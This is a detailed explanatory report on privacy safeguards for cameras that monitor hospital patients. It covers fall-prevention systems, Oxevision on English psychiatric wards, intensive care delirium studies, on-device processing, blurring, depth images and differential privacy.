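# Privacy Safeguards for Cameras That Monitor Hospital Patients

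## What hospital cameras watch for and what patients can lose

Patient camera monitoring is the continuous filming of a patient's room so that software or staff can check on the patient's condition or safety. Hospitals use it mainly to prevent falls. Psychiatric wards in England also use it to check pulse and breathing at night and to alert staff when a patient may be at risk, and intensive care researchers have used it to look for signs of pain and delirium in patients' faces and movements. Because the camera films where patients sleep, wash and receive visitors, hospitals and manufacturers add safeguards. They may analyse the video on site instead of sending it elsewhere, blur it, or keep no copy. They may also post signs, cover the lens, ask for consent, and give people on the ward a way to stop the filming. How well these safeguards protect a patient depends on the camera's purpose and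 who sees the video.

### Falls

Hospital patients fall about 3 to 5 times per 1,000 days of care, according to the review *Watching without walls*. Hospitals have traditionally assigned a sitter, a staff member who stays at the bedside, to patients at the highest risk. Sitters are expensive and hard to find, and American hospitals had more reason to look for a cheaper alternative after Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programmes, stopped reimbursing them for the costs of falls on their wards.

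Many of those hospitals turned to remote watching. Stephen, Pu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 35 studies from hospitals and care homes in *Attitudes Towards Remote Monitoring for Falls Prevention* and described the usual arrangement. A camera with a two-way speaker, fixed in the room or wheeled in on a cart, sends live video to a technician who usually sits elsewhere in the hospital and watches 6 to 15 patients at once. When a patient starts to climb out of bed, the technician talks to the patient over the speaker, calls the nurse or sets off an urgent alarm. In the two studies that measured it, acute patients spent an average of 2.5 to 3.3 days on camera. The practice is largely North American, and 23 of the 27 hospital studies in the review came from the United States. The staff who run the remote service at UCHealth in Colorado reported in *UCHealth's virtual health center* that it could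 watch 144 patients at once by July 2023.

Software can take over the technician's job of noticing when a patient is about to leave a bed or chair. In the systems that Stephen and colleagues describe, a depth sensor measures the distance to each part of the scene, and an algorithm searches those measurements for signs of this movement. It then sends an alert to the nurses' mobile devices or to a screen at their station. A nurse who opens the alert sees masked video, which is altered to hide the patient's identity, in this case by showing a stick figure or a blurred silhouette.

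Stephen and colleagues, who searched the literature in July 2025, found only small pilots of such software, but sales have moved faster than research. In January 2025 the trade publication OR Manager reported in *Health system to pilot AI-powered OR cameras; leaders acknowledge privacy challenges* that about 90 hospitals were using cameras from the American company Artisight, with 400 more under contract. Artisight's product also does other jobs, such as spotting empty operating rooms, so we can't tell from these figures how many beds are monitored. The software is not limited to the United States. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Video Monitoring for Inpatient Fall Prevention* is a study from South Korea.

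### Pulse, breathing and Oxevision

Cameras that read vital signs have spread furthest in English psychiatric hospitals. Staff there may have to check on a patient every 15 minutes, day and night, and each check can wake the person. Oxevision, a system Oxehealth makes for psychiatric bedrooms, lets staff check without opening the door. An infrared camera films the room, and software estimates breathing from chest movement and pulse from slight changes in the light the skin reflects. A nurse taking a reading can see about 15 seconds of video, according to *Do remote monitoring systems compromise patients' rights?*

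Between readings, the software tracks where the patient is. *LIO information for inpatients*, a leaflet from Tees, Esk and Wear Valleys NHS Foundation Trust, says that staff will hear an alert on a handheld device if a patient spends more than three minutes in the bathroom. Staff are also alerted on adult and secure wards when a patient spends two minutes at the bedroom door, and on wards for older people when a patient sits on the edge of the bed. (Oxehealth renamed itself and its product LIO in August 2025, but most public debate still uses the old name.) The leaflet also mentions anonymised video and clear video, meaning video in which people can be recognised.

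Putting cameras in bedrooms was a significant change for these hospitals. Essex Partnership University NHS Foundation Trust acknowledged this in its data protection impact assessment, the written analysis of privacy risks that UK law requires before high-risk data processing begins. The trust already had closed-circuit television around its buildings and in seclusion rooms, where staff isolate patients who may endanger others, but it had none in the bedrooms where it planned to install Oxevision.

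Published estimates of how widely Oxevision is used differ. Williamson (2026), in *‘Creepy’ Bedroom Surveillance Tech a ‘Clear Legal Risk’ for NHS Trusts*, put current use at around 40% of trusts' mental health inpatient services. Hits Radio's *Controversial cameras for monitoring mental health patients subject of inquiry*, a Press Association report, said half of England's mental health trusts used it. The Health Research Authority's *Evaluation of patient safety technology in mental health wards* said around half used camera systems of this kind.

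Most of the gap probably arises because the higher figure includes trusts that have stopped using the systems, while the lower figure describes present use. The Press Association wrote that half of trusts have used Oxevision, and the research authority wrote that half have introduced such systems. Both counts would include trusts that have since stopped. The lower figure also fits the count of at least 20 trusts in *NHS caught using invasive surveillance tech on mental health wards* (Cocker, 2025), since England has roughly fifty mental health trusts.

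Several trusts have withdrawn Oxevision. In 2026 the Lampard Inquiry, a public inquiry into deaths under mental health services in Essex, asked other trusts how they used the system and published four trusts' replies in its *Summary of Oxevision Comparator Trust Evidence* (2026). Leicestershire Partnership NHS Trust (2025) had already disclosed that its contract had ended. The campaign group Stop Oxevision tracked the Essex trust's position in *Lampard Inquiry July 2026 hearings about vision based monitoring (Oxevision/LIO)* (2026).

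| Trust | Where Oxevision runs |
|---|---|
| Oxford Health | 25 of 26 mental health wards |
| Essex Partnership | Bedrooms, with the system off until the patient agrees |
| East London | Seclusion areas only, on 13 wards |
| North East London | Seclusion rooms and the suites that receive people detained by police; withdrawn from most wards |
| Leicestershire Partnership | Nowhere; contract over by November 2025 |
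| South London and Maudsley | Nowhere since 2022 |

The percentage of trusts using cameras is therefore a poor guide to how many patients are monitored. East London, which films only people in seclusion, counts for as much as Oxford, which has the system on nearly every ward. The numbers may change again soon. In October 2026 Patient Safety Learning's *Early Lampard findings could come within weeks* reported that the inquiry's chair, Kate Lampard, would make interim recommendations if she found an urgent risk to patients, and bereaved families have asked her to halt the use of Oxevision.

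### Delirium and the Florida study

Intensive care researchers want cameras to detect delirium, a harder task than raising an alarm. Delirium is a sudden disturbance of attention and awareness. It affects up to half of intensive care patients on ventilators, and routine care misses as many as 70% of cases. Staff test for it at the bedside at intervals, but it comes and goes between tests.

*Intelligent ICU for Autonomous Patient Monitoring Using Pervasive Sensing and Deep Learning* (Davoudi, Malhotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a University of Florida pilot that tried to fill those gaps with continuous measurement. The team recruited 22 patients in surgical intensive care, who gave written consent themselves or through a surrogate. Two withdrew before data collection, one left intensive care before it began, and two stayed for less than a full day, leaving 17 for analysis. Each wore movement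 sensors on the wrist, arm and ankle, while other devices measured light and noise. A camera against the wall, with 10x zoom for the face, took 15 frames a second of the patient for up to seven days.

Software worked through the video in steps, with accuracy that varied from task to task:

- Face detection found every face in the picture, including those of nurses and visitors.
- Face recognition then decided which face was the patient's, having learned it from seven seconds of images.
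- A further program scored the movements of individual facial muscles and combined them into expressions. A lowered brow, raised cheeks, tightened lids, a wrinkled nose and closed eyes together counted as pain.
- Pose estimation, which locates the body's joints in an image and returns them as coordinates, separated lying from sitting and standing.

The team tested patients for delirium every day and compared the four who were delirious throughout with the eight who never were, leaving out the five who were delirious on only some days. The delirious patients moved their heads less, differed in every facial movement that the software scored, and had more people coming into their rooms at night. These differences were statistically significant, but the facial ones rest on millions of frames of the same few faces, and four patients are too few to represent delirious patients in general. The pilot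 did show that the equipment could run for days in a working intensive care unit.

Davoudi and colleagues also listed their privacy measures. They posted signs warning that recording was in session and fitted the camera with a sliding lens cover. They kept sound levels but no speech. Nurses and family caregivers could stop the recording at any time with a touchscreen, and could also delete scenes. The list does not mention patients among the people who could use the screen.

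Even with these precautions, the team stored a large amount of clear video. They kept the footage on a secure on-site computer until the patient was discharged, then moved it to a secure server. Annotators labelled tens of thousands of frames by hand to train and check the software. Davoudi and colleagues called privacy a major concern for any such system, and suggested that a later version for everyday use could analyse video live and store none.

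Several years on, delirium research still depends on stored video. *Harnessing the Power of Technology to Transform Delirium Severity Measurement* (Raghu, Nalaie and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger Mayo Clinic project that builds on the Florida pilot and aims to measure the severity of delirium as well as detect it. The team plans to film 400 patients aged 50 or over around the clock, with one to three cameras in each room, for at least 72 hours unless the patient leaves or dies sooner. Software will combine the video with the patient's medical record to produce a severity score. A trial with 30 patients will then test whether nurses, patients and families find the score acceptable.

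By March 2025, Raghu and colleagues had approached 665 eligible patients and enrolled 150, fewer than one in four. People turn down research in intensive care for many reasons, so this figure does not measure how many objected to cameras.

The Mayo team changed the stop control (the button, screen or procedure that halts filming) so that patients can use it as well as staff and families. For patients who lack capacity (the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision when it must be made), the researchers ask a proxy, then check with the patient once the patient regains it. Their software needs the patient's face, so they cannot remove identity from the video. They store it on an encrypted computer that only approved staff can open.

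### What a patient can lose

Research on falls offers little help in describing harm, because only five of the 27 hospital studies in the review by Stephen and colleagues covered the attitudes of patients or families. The fullest accounts of harm come from complaints and inquiry evidence about psychiatric wards. Six harms recur in those accounts and in the precautions researchers take: exposure of the body, viewing by people with no need to see, distress at being watched, loss of control, leaks, and secondary use (using footage or data for something other than the patient's own care).

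A live feed harms patients in the moment, to the extent that someone is watching or they believe someone is, but a recording can harm them years later, when strangers see it.

A live picture is enough to expose a patient's body. Intensive care nurses commonly wash patients in bed, and the Florida camera faced the patient from the wall, so it would have filmed the washing unless somebody slid its cover across or stopped the recording.

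Whether the wrong people see such a picture depends on where the screens are. Williamson (2026) reported in *NHS Trust Spent Millions on Controversial ‘Spy Camera’ Tech* that Oxevision's unblurred live video goes to handheld devices and to wall monitors that staff can look at whenever they like. A colleague standing by the monitor may therefore see a patient without having a reason to look, such as checking the patient's breathing.

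A camera can distress a patient even when nobody is watching. In 2026 the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman, which handles complaints about the NHS, partly upheld a complaint from a former patient of the Essex trust known as Miss B. It found that Oxevision had "exacerbated her feelings of anxiety, vulnerability and fear", and told the trust to pay her £925, according to Williamson's report on the ruling. Illness can make the distress worse. Sophie Alderman, who died by suicide in an Essex hospital in 2022, had a fear of being spied on, and her mother told the Lampard Inquiry that the camera in her bedroom fed her paranoia. This is a bereaved parent's account rather than a formal finding like the ombudsman's. Laura Cozens, head of patient safety at Oxevision's manufacturer, told the inquiry that the platform "may not be suitable for everyone". Asked whether filming a patient 24 hours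 a day was a very significant invasion of privacy, she answered "Possibly, yes", in testimony reported by Hits Radio.

Patients can also be harmed by losing control over whether they are filmed, even if they don't feel afraid and nobody misuses the images. Georgia, a former inpatient quoted in King's College London's *Little evidence to support increasing use of surveillance technology*, had no chance to consent to the filming and found out about it when a nurse mentioned losing sight of her.

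Leaks are mostly a danger with recordings. The researchers cannot remove the faces from the Mayo Clinic's video, so anyone who obtained a copy could see who the patients were and what condition they were in over days of intensive care. Encryption and short access lists make theft less likely, but they don't make the video less revealing. Live video carries a smaller risk of leaks, because staff can photograph a ward monitor whatever the hospital's policy on storage.

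Secondary use also depends on whether the hospital stores recordings. East London's trust told the Lampard Inquiry that it installed Oxevision in seclusion rooms mainly to reduce the risk of harm. Staff there use it for spot checks of pulse and breathing, but they can also request recordings for incident reviews and investigations. Such use may serve the patient. The Care Quality Commission, England's care regulator, says in its *Brief guide* that these systems should not double as closed-circuit television, but it allows exceptions, for instance where the video might corroborate an allegation that staff abused a patient. A hospital that stores no recordings removes most of the risk of leaks and secondary use, but it also loses that evidence.

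## How video can be analysed without leaving the hospital

Local processing means running the image software in the camera, at the bedside or on a computer inside the hospital, so that the hospital doesn't have to send video to a remote server. It mainly guards against leaks and secondary use, because an outside company can't lose or reuse footage that it never receives. It doesn't help a patient who finds the camera itself distressing, or limit what staff see on the ward's screens. Each step of the analysis turns the picture into something smaller and usually less revealing, and a system can send out the result of any step, so the amount of protection depends on which computer does which step.

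### From lens to alert

Davoudi and colleagues fully described the early steps in their report on the Florida intensive care pilot. They ran the software on recorded video after each patient's discharge, so it never alerted anyone, but a live system has to do much the same work on every frame.

A face detector first draws a box around every face in each frame. On 65,000 frames in which annotators had marked the faces by hand, the Florida detector reached a mean average precision of 0.94, where a perfect score is 1. This measure combines precision, the share of the program's boxes that contain a face, with recall, the share of real faces that get a box. The program gives each box a confidence score, and a stricter cut-off raises precision but lowers recall. Average precision is the precision averaged over all levels of recall, and the mean is then taken over categories or groups. A score of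 0.94 therefore doesn't mean that the program found 94% of the faces.

Face recognition then picks out the patient. The Florida team used FaceNet, a neural network from Google that converts a face into a list of numbers. Two pictures of the same person give similar lists. The software compares each new list with those it already holds for the patient and accepts a match when the probability is at least 0.9. Mean average precision at this step was 0.80. It was lower for patients with delirium, the study's main focus, than for those without it (0.75 versus 0.82).

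Another program locates the joints. One part of its network marks where each kind of joint probably is, and another marks the direction of each limb, so the software can connect an elbow to the same person's wrist when several people stand close together. From the joints, it calculates the limbs' apparent lengths and the angles between them, which change with posture. When a person sits, for example, the knees bend and the thighs look shorter from the front. A classifier compares these measurements with labelled examples and assigns the frame the posture of the most similar ones. If a joint is out of sight, the software fills in the missing values from similar examples.

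The posture classifier reached an F1 score of 0.94. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low. The software correctly classified 94.5% of lying frames and 92.9% of frames with a patient in a chair, but only 83.8% of standing frames. Davoudi and colleagues put the largest error at 11.3% and described it as seated patients classed as standing. That doesn't fit with 92.9% accuracy for chairs, which leaves only 7.1% of those frames misclassified. The reverse error, standing patients classed as seated, matches their figures better. The direction of the error matters for falls, because software that mistakes a standing patient for a seated one will miss the moment when a nurse should come.

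Someone still has to write a rule that turns a posture or position into an alert. LookDeep Health, a Californian company that monitors patients at high risk of falling, published its rules in *Continuous patient monitoring with AI* (2025). Its software analyses one frame a second and labels every person as patient, staff or other. It records the patient as alone when it detects nobody else, and smooths the result over five seconds so that a single bad frame doesn't change it. A remote observer marks a safety zone on the image, and the software tracks whether the patient crosses its edge. The system sends an alert when a risk indicator turns from green to yellow or red (Gabriel, Rehani and colleagues, *Exposure-Normalized Bed and Chair Fall Rates via Continuous AI Monitoring*, 2026).

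*STICKFIGURE* (Han and Wu, 2026) describes a prototype camera of the same name from the University of Hong Kong that uses each frame for about a tenth of a second. The camera's chip copies the newest frame into working memory, extracts 12 joints, sends out their coordinates and then discards the picture, which is no longer needed. If more frames arrive while the chip is busy, it skips to the latest one, so pictures don't queue up.

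### What newer models achieve

Small models trained on hospital images now do simple tasks well inside the patient's room. On LookDeep's test set of 10,000 frames, the fifth version of the company's own model found people with an F1 score of 0.91, compared with 0.41 for an off-the-shelf detector. It also scored 0.98 at picking out the patient and 0.92 at deciding whether the patient was alone. LookDeep compared an earlier, weaker version with human reviewers' logs for ten patients, and the two agreed about 84% of the time by day and 80% by night.

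Patients in bed are harder to analyse than people who are sitting or standing. Liu, Yin and Ostadabbas (2017), in *In-Bed Pose Estimation*, photographed mannequins in a simulated hospital room and gave the pictures to a pose model trained on sports and everyday scenes. The model placed 67.1% of joints, but only 40.8% of wrists, within a fifth of a torso's length of the true position. After some retraining on in-bed pictures, it placed 86.7% of joints correctly. Liu and colleagues wrote that camera methods stop working when a sheet covers the body, a problem they did not solve and that Davoudi and colleagues also had in Florida.

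General-purpose models that take in video and text and answer in text can describe far more than posture. *TRACER* (Durante, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine of them on 397 one-minute clips from Stanford's intensive care rooms, without any training on hospital video. Each model had to report which of 15 actions appeared, such as a patient gesturing or a clinician touching the patient. The best, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, found 61.0% of the actions, and 78.3% of those it reported were correct, which gives an F1 score of 68.6 out of 100. The best open-weight model, which a hospital can download and run on its own computers, scored 48.4 because it found only 34.8% of the actions. Random answers in the right proportions would have scored 44.8.

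That gap of 20 points is the main technical argument against local processing for open-ended tasks. It may be an overstatement, since none of the four open-weight models tested had more than about nine billion parameters, and a hospital with a good server could run a larger one. Durante and colleagues also found that open-weight models reasoned well once Gemini had turned the video into text, and one of them beat a cheaper Gemini model. The reverse would be better for privacy, because local models do badly at the step that needs the patient's picture.

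The Stanford team's system also provides a rare measure of how much accuracy a hospital loses by discarding its video frames. The system takes notes on every minute of video and can reopen the original clip when a clinician asks a question. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, access to the clips raised accuracy on 144 multiple-choice questions from 69.9% to 76.9%. The largest rise, about 15 points, came on questions about events shorter than five minutes. With Qwen3.5 9B, the strongest open-weight model in the earlier test, accuracy fell slightly, from 59.2% to 57.9%. These figures are rough because the questions concern only two patients, but they suggest that keeping clear video helps only when a strong model can re-examine it.

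### The stored face template

To recognise a patient's face, a program needs something to compare it with. The Florida team filmed each patient for seven seconds and ran the 105 pictures from each video through FaceNet. The software stored the resulting lists of numbers, which together form a face template.

To recognise a patient by face, a camera that discards every frame must still keep a template, a set of numbers describing the face, for as long as it monitors the patient. Anyone who had the template and the same software could search other footage for that person. A promise to store no video doesn't cover the template, and the hospital has to delete it separately when the patient leaves. The software also has to convert the face of every nurse and visitor into numbers to check whether they are the patient.

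Seven seconds also gives a limited sample, because the pictures all have the same light and nearly the same angle. A patient in intensive care may later have a bandage, a breathing mask or a swollen face, and updating the template means taking more pictures.

LookDeep's software doesn't use a template. Annotators labelled people in more than 40,000 frames as patient, staff or other, and the detector learned to tell them apart by their appearance in the scene. It identifies roles rather than individuals, so it couldn't distinguish between patients in a shared room. The annotators also had to flag patients in street clothes as exceptions, which suggests that clothing is one of the cues. Identifying a role is usually enough for fall alerts in a single room, but researchers who study delirium by analysing expressions over several days need to be sure they have the right patient's face.

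### Four places to run the software

| Where the software runs | What crosses the network | Who could get at clear video | Hardware | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the camera | Joint coordinates or alerts | Whoever controls the camera's software | One low-power chip per camera | Lowest |
| At the bedside | Results, plus any frames the operator keeps | The same people, and anyone who can log in to the unit or remove it | A small computer per room | Good for simple tasks |
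| On a hospital server | Clear video, inside the hospital | Hospital IT staff, their contractors and intruders on the internal network | A shared server with graphics processors | Good for simple tasks, weaker on open-ended ones |
| In the cloud | Clear video, over the internet | All of the above, and the cloud company or anyone who steals a login | Little on site, but a charge for each hour of video | Highest |

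Encryption protects video while it travels over a cable or wireless link, but the computer that analyses the video has to decrypt it first. Privacy therefore depends mostly on who has access to that computer. Analysing the video closer to the camera reduces the number of people with access.

StickFigure goes furthest in this direction. Its chip has one megabyte of working memory, shared by the camera, the software and the pictures. Han and Wu compared their model with a pair of larger models that have about 28 times as many parameters and need about 150 times as much computation per frame. On a public dataset of 20 everyday activities, software that worked from StickFigure's joints named the right activity 75.0% of the time, against 90.3% for the larger models. To save power, the camera checks for movement once a second and starts the full analysis only when something moves, which cuts the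 chip's current by about 63% in an empty or still room. Liu and colleagues proposed a similar trigger in 2017 for privacy reasons, because it makes it realistic to use a small bedside processor instead of sending out a whole night of raw video.

Han and Wu tested the camera on public datasets, at three indoor sites and with one elderly person over three days, but not in a hospital. The camera follows one person at a time, but a hospital room often contains several.

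LookDeep's device holds a camera and a processor with a dedicated AI chip in one unit about 15 centimetres square, which staff wheel in on a cart. The device shrinks, compresses and analyses each frame itself, and sends the results over the network to a Google cloud database: where the people and furniture are, who is staff and who is the patient, how much movement there is, and whether the patient is alone. At regular intervals the system also stores an anonymised frame for quality checks and training. The live analysis runs on unblurred frames, but when LookDeep tested the effect of blurring faces, the latest version's results differed by only 0.02 on the F1 scale, so the software hardly needs faces for its task.

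The Florida team estimated that its equipment would cost less than $300 per room. That can't include the graphics card the team used to train and test the models, which alone sold for more. A hospital server spreads this cost over many rooms, but every camera then has to send clear video across the internal network all day.

A cloud service replaces the cost of a server with a running charge. To analyse about 60,000 camera-hours, Durante and colleagues chose a Gemini model that scored 62.2 and cost less than a tenth as much as their most accurate model, which scored 68.6. The cloud therefore loses part of its accuracy advantage when cameras run around the clock.

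### How much data one room produces

If a camera films at 15 frames a second, as the cameras in Florida and Stanford did, and its compressed video runs at 4 megabits a second, it produces about 43 gigabytes a day. The 4-megabit rate is only an illustration, since the real rate depends on the resolution and compression.

The camera could send joint positions instead of pictures. Pose software commonly tracks 17 joints and records a horizontal position, a vertical position and a confidence score for each. At four bytes a number, that is 204 bytes per frame, or about 0.26 gigabytes for the day's 1,296,000 frames, roughly 1/160 of the size of the video. StickFigure tracks 12 joints and sends about eight 76-byte records a second, which would come to about 0.05 gigabytes over a full day of continuous output.

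At 4 megabits a second, a week of one patient's video takes up about 300 gigabytes, and Stanford's 60,000 camera-hours would fill more than 100 terabytes. These sizes give hospitals a practical reason, apart from privacy, to process video locally.

The difference in size also makes leaks easier to detect. If a camera that should send only joint coordinates begins to stream video, its traffic rises more than a hundredfold, and the hospital's network staff can see this without opening the data. Han and Wu suggest, but have not built, a limit in the camera itself that would accept only records in the right format and send them no faster than the normal rate. A speed limit alone would slow a leak but not stop it. At StickFigure's normal rate, sending one of its small uncompressed frames would take just over a minute.

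A file of one day's joint positions is small, but it still shows when the patient slept, got up and moved about, whether or not a stick figure hides the patient's identity.

### Where local processing breaks down

The weakest point is control of the device. Han and Wu treat the chip and its built-in software as trusted, so their privacy claim holds only if nobody tampers with that software. The camera briefly holds every frame in memory, and anyone who can change the software can make the camera send those frames. Manufacturers often need remote access to diagnose faults, and an engineer who logs in to do so may be able to open the live picture. A hospital can reduce the risk by opening the connection only during a repair, logging each session and blocking the camera from contacting any address it doesn't need. Han and Wu's protection also doesn't cover the network, the receiving applications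 or any stored history of joint positions, so the hospital has to secure those itself.

Software updates create a different problem, because better models usually need more images. LookDeep improved its detector over five releases by adding labelled frames from hospitals. To protect patients, annotators marked the faces on fully blurred images. The company then blurred only the faces in the unblurred originals and used the results for training. Gabriel and colleagues state that LookDeep blurred all video before storing it. But the company needed the unblurred frames after the annotators had finished, so somebody must have kept those frames at least until then.

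StickFigure has its own exception during set-up, when the camera takes a picture of the empty room and a separate computer uses it to adapt the model. With this method, the camera placed between 66.3% and 74.2% of joints correctly at the three sites, meaning within a tenth of the person's size in the picture. When Han and Wu used labelled images of the person the camera would watch, the figure rose to between 80.1% and 84.3%. Reaching that accuracy in a hospital requires collecting and labelling pictures of patients. The empty-room picture is easier to make safe, because a version shrunk to 36 by 36 pixels worked about as well as the full one.

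Training could also happen on the device. In federated learning, each device trains on its own data and sends only the updated model parameters to a central server, which combines them. *Toward Dignity-Aware AI* (2025) describes a plan to do this at Toyohashi University of Technology in Japan, using floor-pressure and motion sensors instead of cameras. The team had built the test room but was still collecting data, so the plan does not yet show how well the method would work for hospital video.

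Local processing can also break down when the software can't analyse the video. The Florida program that reads facial muscles succeeded on only 70.1% of the frames the team gave it. Breathing equipment, bandages, blankets and people standing in the way all hide the face. *Continuous patient monitoring with AI* proposes that future versions raise an alert when the model's confidence stays unexpectedly low. Whoever receives that alert will probably want to look at the room. Before buying a system, a hospital should therefore find out whether a unit that fails shuts down or starts streaming video.

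Some video may leave the room even when the software works, because LookDeep's remote observer has to see an image of the room to mark the safety zone on it. The computer analysis is local, but the service still depends on a person watching from elsewhere.

Finally, a hospital may keep video on site at first and move it later, as the Florida team did when each patient was discharged. Davoudi and colleagues say only that the server receiving the recordings was secure, so it is unclear whether it was inside the hospital. Gabriel and colleagues reused LookDeep's stored clips, giving 81 de-identified clips of falls and other events to three Gemini models to test how well they could recognise a fall and judge when it happened.

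Stanford's recordings were later used in a way that people could not have expected at the time. The hospital began filming in August 2021, more than two years before Google released its first Gemini model. Durante and colleagues later ran the footage through several Gemini models under a data agreement that allowed no other company's proprietary models. An ethics board approved the study. The researchers wrote that they had not explicitly discussed consent or the surveillance of staff, and that hospitals must settle both before they deploy such a system.

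## Blurred images, stick figures and depth cameras

A hospital that has to show or store images of a patient's room can mask them first so that viewers learn less about the patient. Masking mainly limits exposure of the body and makes a leak less harmful. Like local processing, it does little for a patient who fears the camera itself. Every masking method discards information that the software or the nurse sometimes needs.

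### Blurring

The neurocritical care unit at University Hospital Zurich points cameras at the bedsides of its 12-bed ward and stores only blurred video. Emberger, Boss and colleagues (2023) describe the system in *Video object detection for privacy-preserving patient monitoring in intensive care*. FFmpeg, a common video program, replaces each pixel with the average of the 13-by-13-pixel block around it. A single white pixel (brightness 255) on a black background becomes a patch of 169 pixels with a brightness of about 1.5, too faint to notice. A sharp edge between black and white becomes a gradual transition 13 pixels wide.

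The filter hides less when the person appears larger in the picture. The Zurich frames are 640 pixels wide. If one frame covered three metres of the room, 13 pixels would span about six centimetres, which is wider than an eye. The same filter on a close-up of the face would leave the eyes and mouth easy to make out.

The unit wanted software that could tell when staff were at the bedside, because moving a patient disturbs the sensors and sets off false alarms. Emberger and colleagues labelled 196 short clips by hand and trained a small detector to draw boxes around beds, medical devices, patients and staff. A box counted as correct if its overlap with the hand-drawn box was at least half of their combined area. On this test, the standard detector reached a mean average precision of 87.2%. The team then replaced the detector's three colour channels with a greyscale picture, a map of the pixels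 that had changed since the previous frame, and the boxes from that frame. This raised the score to 88.9% and cut training from 119 passes through the data to 10.

Both versions scored only 58.1% for staff, the category that matters most for explaining false alarms, and more than 95% for every other category. The blur may be responsible, but the team had no unblurred video for comparison. They also split the data by frame, so nearly identical neighbouring frames could end up in both the training and test sets. The detector would probably score lower on a new patient.

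In *Differentially Private 2D Human Pose Estimation*, Sivangi, Henderson and Deligianni (2025) compare how well software locates people's joints in clear and blurred pictures, using a public collection of about 40,000 labelled people rather than patients. They counted a joint as correct if the software placed it within half a head's size of its true position. A model adapted to clear pictures placed 89.4% of joints correctly, and one adapted to blurred pictures placed 83.6%. Accuracy fell from 83.6% to 75.2% for wrists, but by less than three percentage points for heads.

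Both models had first been trained on clear pictures from another public collection. When Sivangi and colleagues trained a model from scratch on blurred pictures alone, it placed only 18.0% of joints correctly, compared with 76.9% for clear pictures. A hospital that keeps only blurred video will therefore probably need software trained on clear pictures of other people.

### Depth images and silhouettes

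A depth camera records distances but not colour, so it doesn't capture skin tone or the writing on a wristband. Its measurements can still show the shape of a face. Chou, Tan and colleagues (2018) point out in *Privacy-Preserving Action Recognition for Smart Hospitals using Low-Resolution Depth Images* that other researchers had already recognised faces with Microsoft's Kinect, a depth sensor made for video games.

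The Stanford team therefore shrank its depth images from 224 by 224 pixels to 14 by 14. This reduced faces from at most 56 pixels wide to at most 3.5. Earlier research had suggested that facial features become unreadable at about 15 by 15 pixels. Shrinking the images only to 56 by 56 pixels left faces up to 14 pixels wide, which Chou and colleagues described as weaker protection.

They tested the images on two tasks. The first was to spot people using hand-gel dispensers in two hospital units, with 113,379 images. Accuracy was 94.5% at full size and 92.6% at 14 by 14. These percentages make the software look better than it is, because only about 11% of the images showed someone using a dispenser. If the test images had the same mix, a program that always answered "no" would have been right 89% of the time. A better measure is the area under the curve, the chance that the software gives a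 higher score to a random image with dispenser use than to one without. It fell only from 0.987 to 0.974.

For the second task, ten actors got in and out of beds and chairs in a simulated intensive care room. Average accuracy fell from 68.8% to 66.0%, but performance fell more for getting out of a chair, an action that a fall alert has to detect. The area under the curve for that action fell from 0.845 to 0.724. The team recorded only 316 actions and tested on a tenth of the data, so even this larger drop is uncertain. The participating hospitals had raised privacy concerns about colour video, so Chou and colleagues couldn't measure how much accuracy they lost by switching to depth images.

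The team also trained software on public depth videos to sharpen the small images. Sharpening raised accuracy on the dispenser task to 95.9% but lowered accuracy on the actors to 62.6%. Such software can't recover a patient's real features because it fills in missing detail with shapes learned from its training data.

Chou and colleagues shrank detailed images after capturing them, so anyone who controlled the camera's software could have kept the originals. They note that a hospital could use a low-resolution sensor instead. Such a sensor never captures the detail, so it is safer than any filter that software can switch off.

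A silhouette removes still more detail, because software marks each pixel only as person or background. Chou and colleagues found that outlines were enough for basic actions such as lying in bed, but wrote that finer tasks, especially those involving objects, need colour. A silhouette hides bare skin, but it can still show that someone is undressing or sitting on a commode.

### Stick figures and radar

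A stick figure shows only the joints that pose estimation has found and the lines between them. It leaves out the body's outline, the clothes and the room, so it protects privacy better than the other pictures nurses commonly see. But without those details, nurses can't check whether the figure is right. If the software misplaces a knee, they see only the mistake, whereas blurred video may still show that the patient is lying down. A stick figure also can't show a trailing drip line or blood on the floor.

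Radar produces no picture. The device sends out radio waves and compares the returning wave with the one it sent. At 60 gigahertz, a frequency common in small radar sensors, the wave is five millimetres long. If the chest rises by one millimetre, the round trip shortens by two millimetres and the returning wave shifts by two fifths of a cycle. This shift is easy to measure, even through a blanket in the dark. The heartbeat moves the chest much less than breathing does, so software has to separate a small, fast signal from a large, slow one, and any turn in bed hides both. Nurses also can't use radar to see who is in the bed.

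### Noise added during training

Models can memorise parts of their training data, and attackers can sometimes reconstruct pictures from a finished model. This matters to patients whose footage hospitals or companies use to improve software. Differential privacy limits what any one record can contribute. Suppose that two training sets, d and d′, are identical except for one image. A training method M is differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

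P[M(d) is in S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(d′) is in S] + δ.

The parameter ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection, and δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for failure. With ε at 0.8, including any one image in the training data can make any result at most about 2.2 times as likely, apart from that allowance. Developers usually achieve this by calculating how each training image would change the model, capping the size of that change, and adding random noise to the sum of the capped changes.

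Sivangi and colleagues measured how much accuracy pose estimation loses at ε = 0.8. They also tried their own method, which adds noise only to what the model learns from the clear pictures and then filters some of that noise out.

| How the model was adapted | Joints placed correctly |
|---|---|
| Clear pictures, no noise | 89.4% |
| Blurred pictures only, no noise | 83.6% |
| Clear pictures, standard noise | 78.2% |
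| Clear pictures with filtered noise, plus blurred pictures without noise | 82.6% |

By these figures, the new method recovers about 40% of the accuracy that standard noise removes, although the abstract gives 73%. It still does slightly worse than using blurred pictures alone. It also treats the blurred version of each training picture as public, so its privacy guarantee covers only the detail that blurring removes and does not protect a patient who is recognisable in the blurred picture.

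Hospital video raises a further problem because the guarantee applies to single images. Ten images of one patient, less than a second of film at 15 frames a second, raise the effective ε from 0.8 to 8 and the factor of 2.2 to nearly 3,000. A hospital would have to treat all of a patient's frames as one record, which generally requires more noise or many more patients. Even then, differential privacy protects only the people in the training pictures, not the patients the finished software monitors.

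### What a masked picture still gives away

Blurring is arithmetic, so an attacker who knows the filter can try to reverse it. For the Zurich blur, the direct method is to subtract neighbouring averages and multiply the result by 169. This also multiplies the small errors from rounding each average to a whole number. The combined error can reach 338 brightness levels on a scale of 0 to 255, which ruins the reconstruction.

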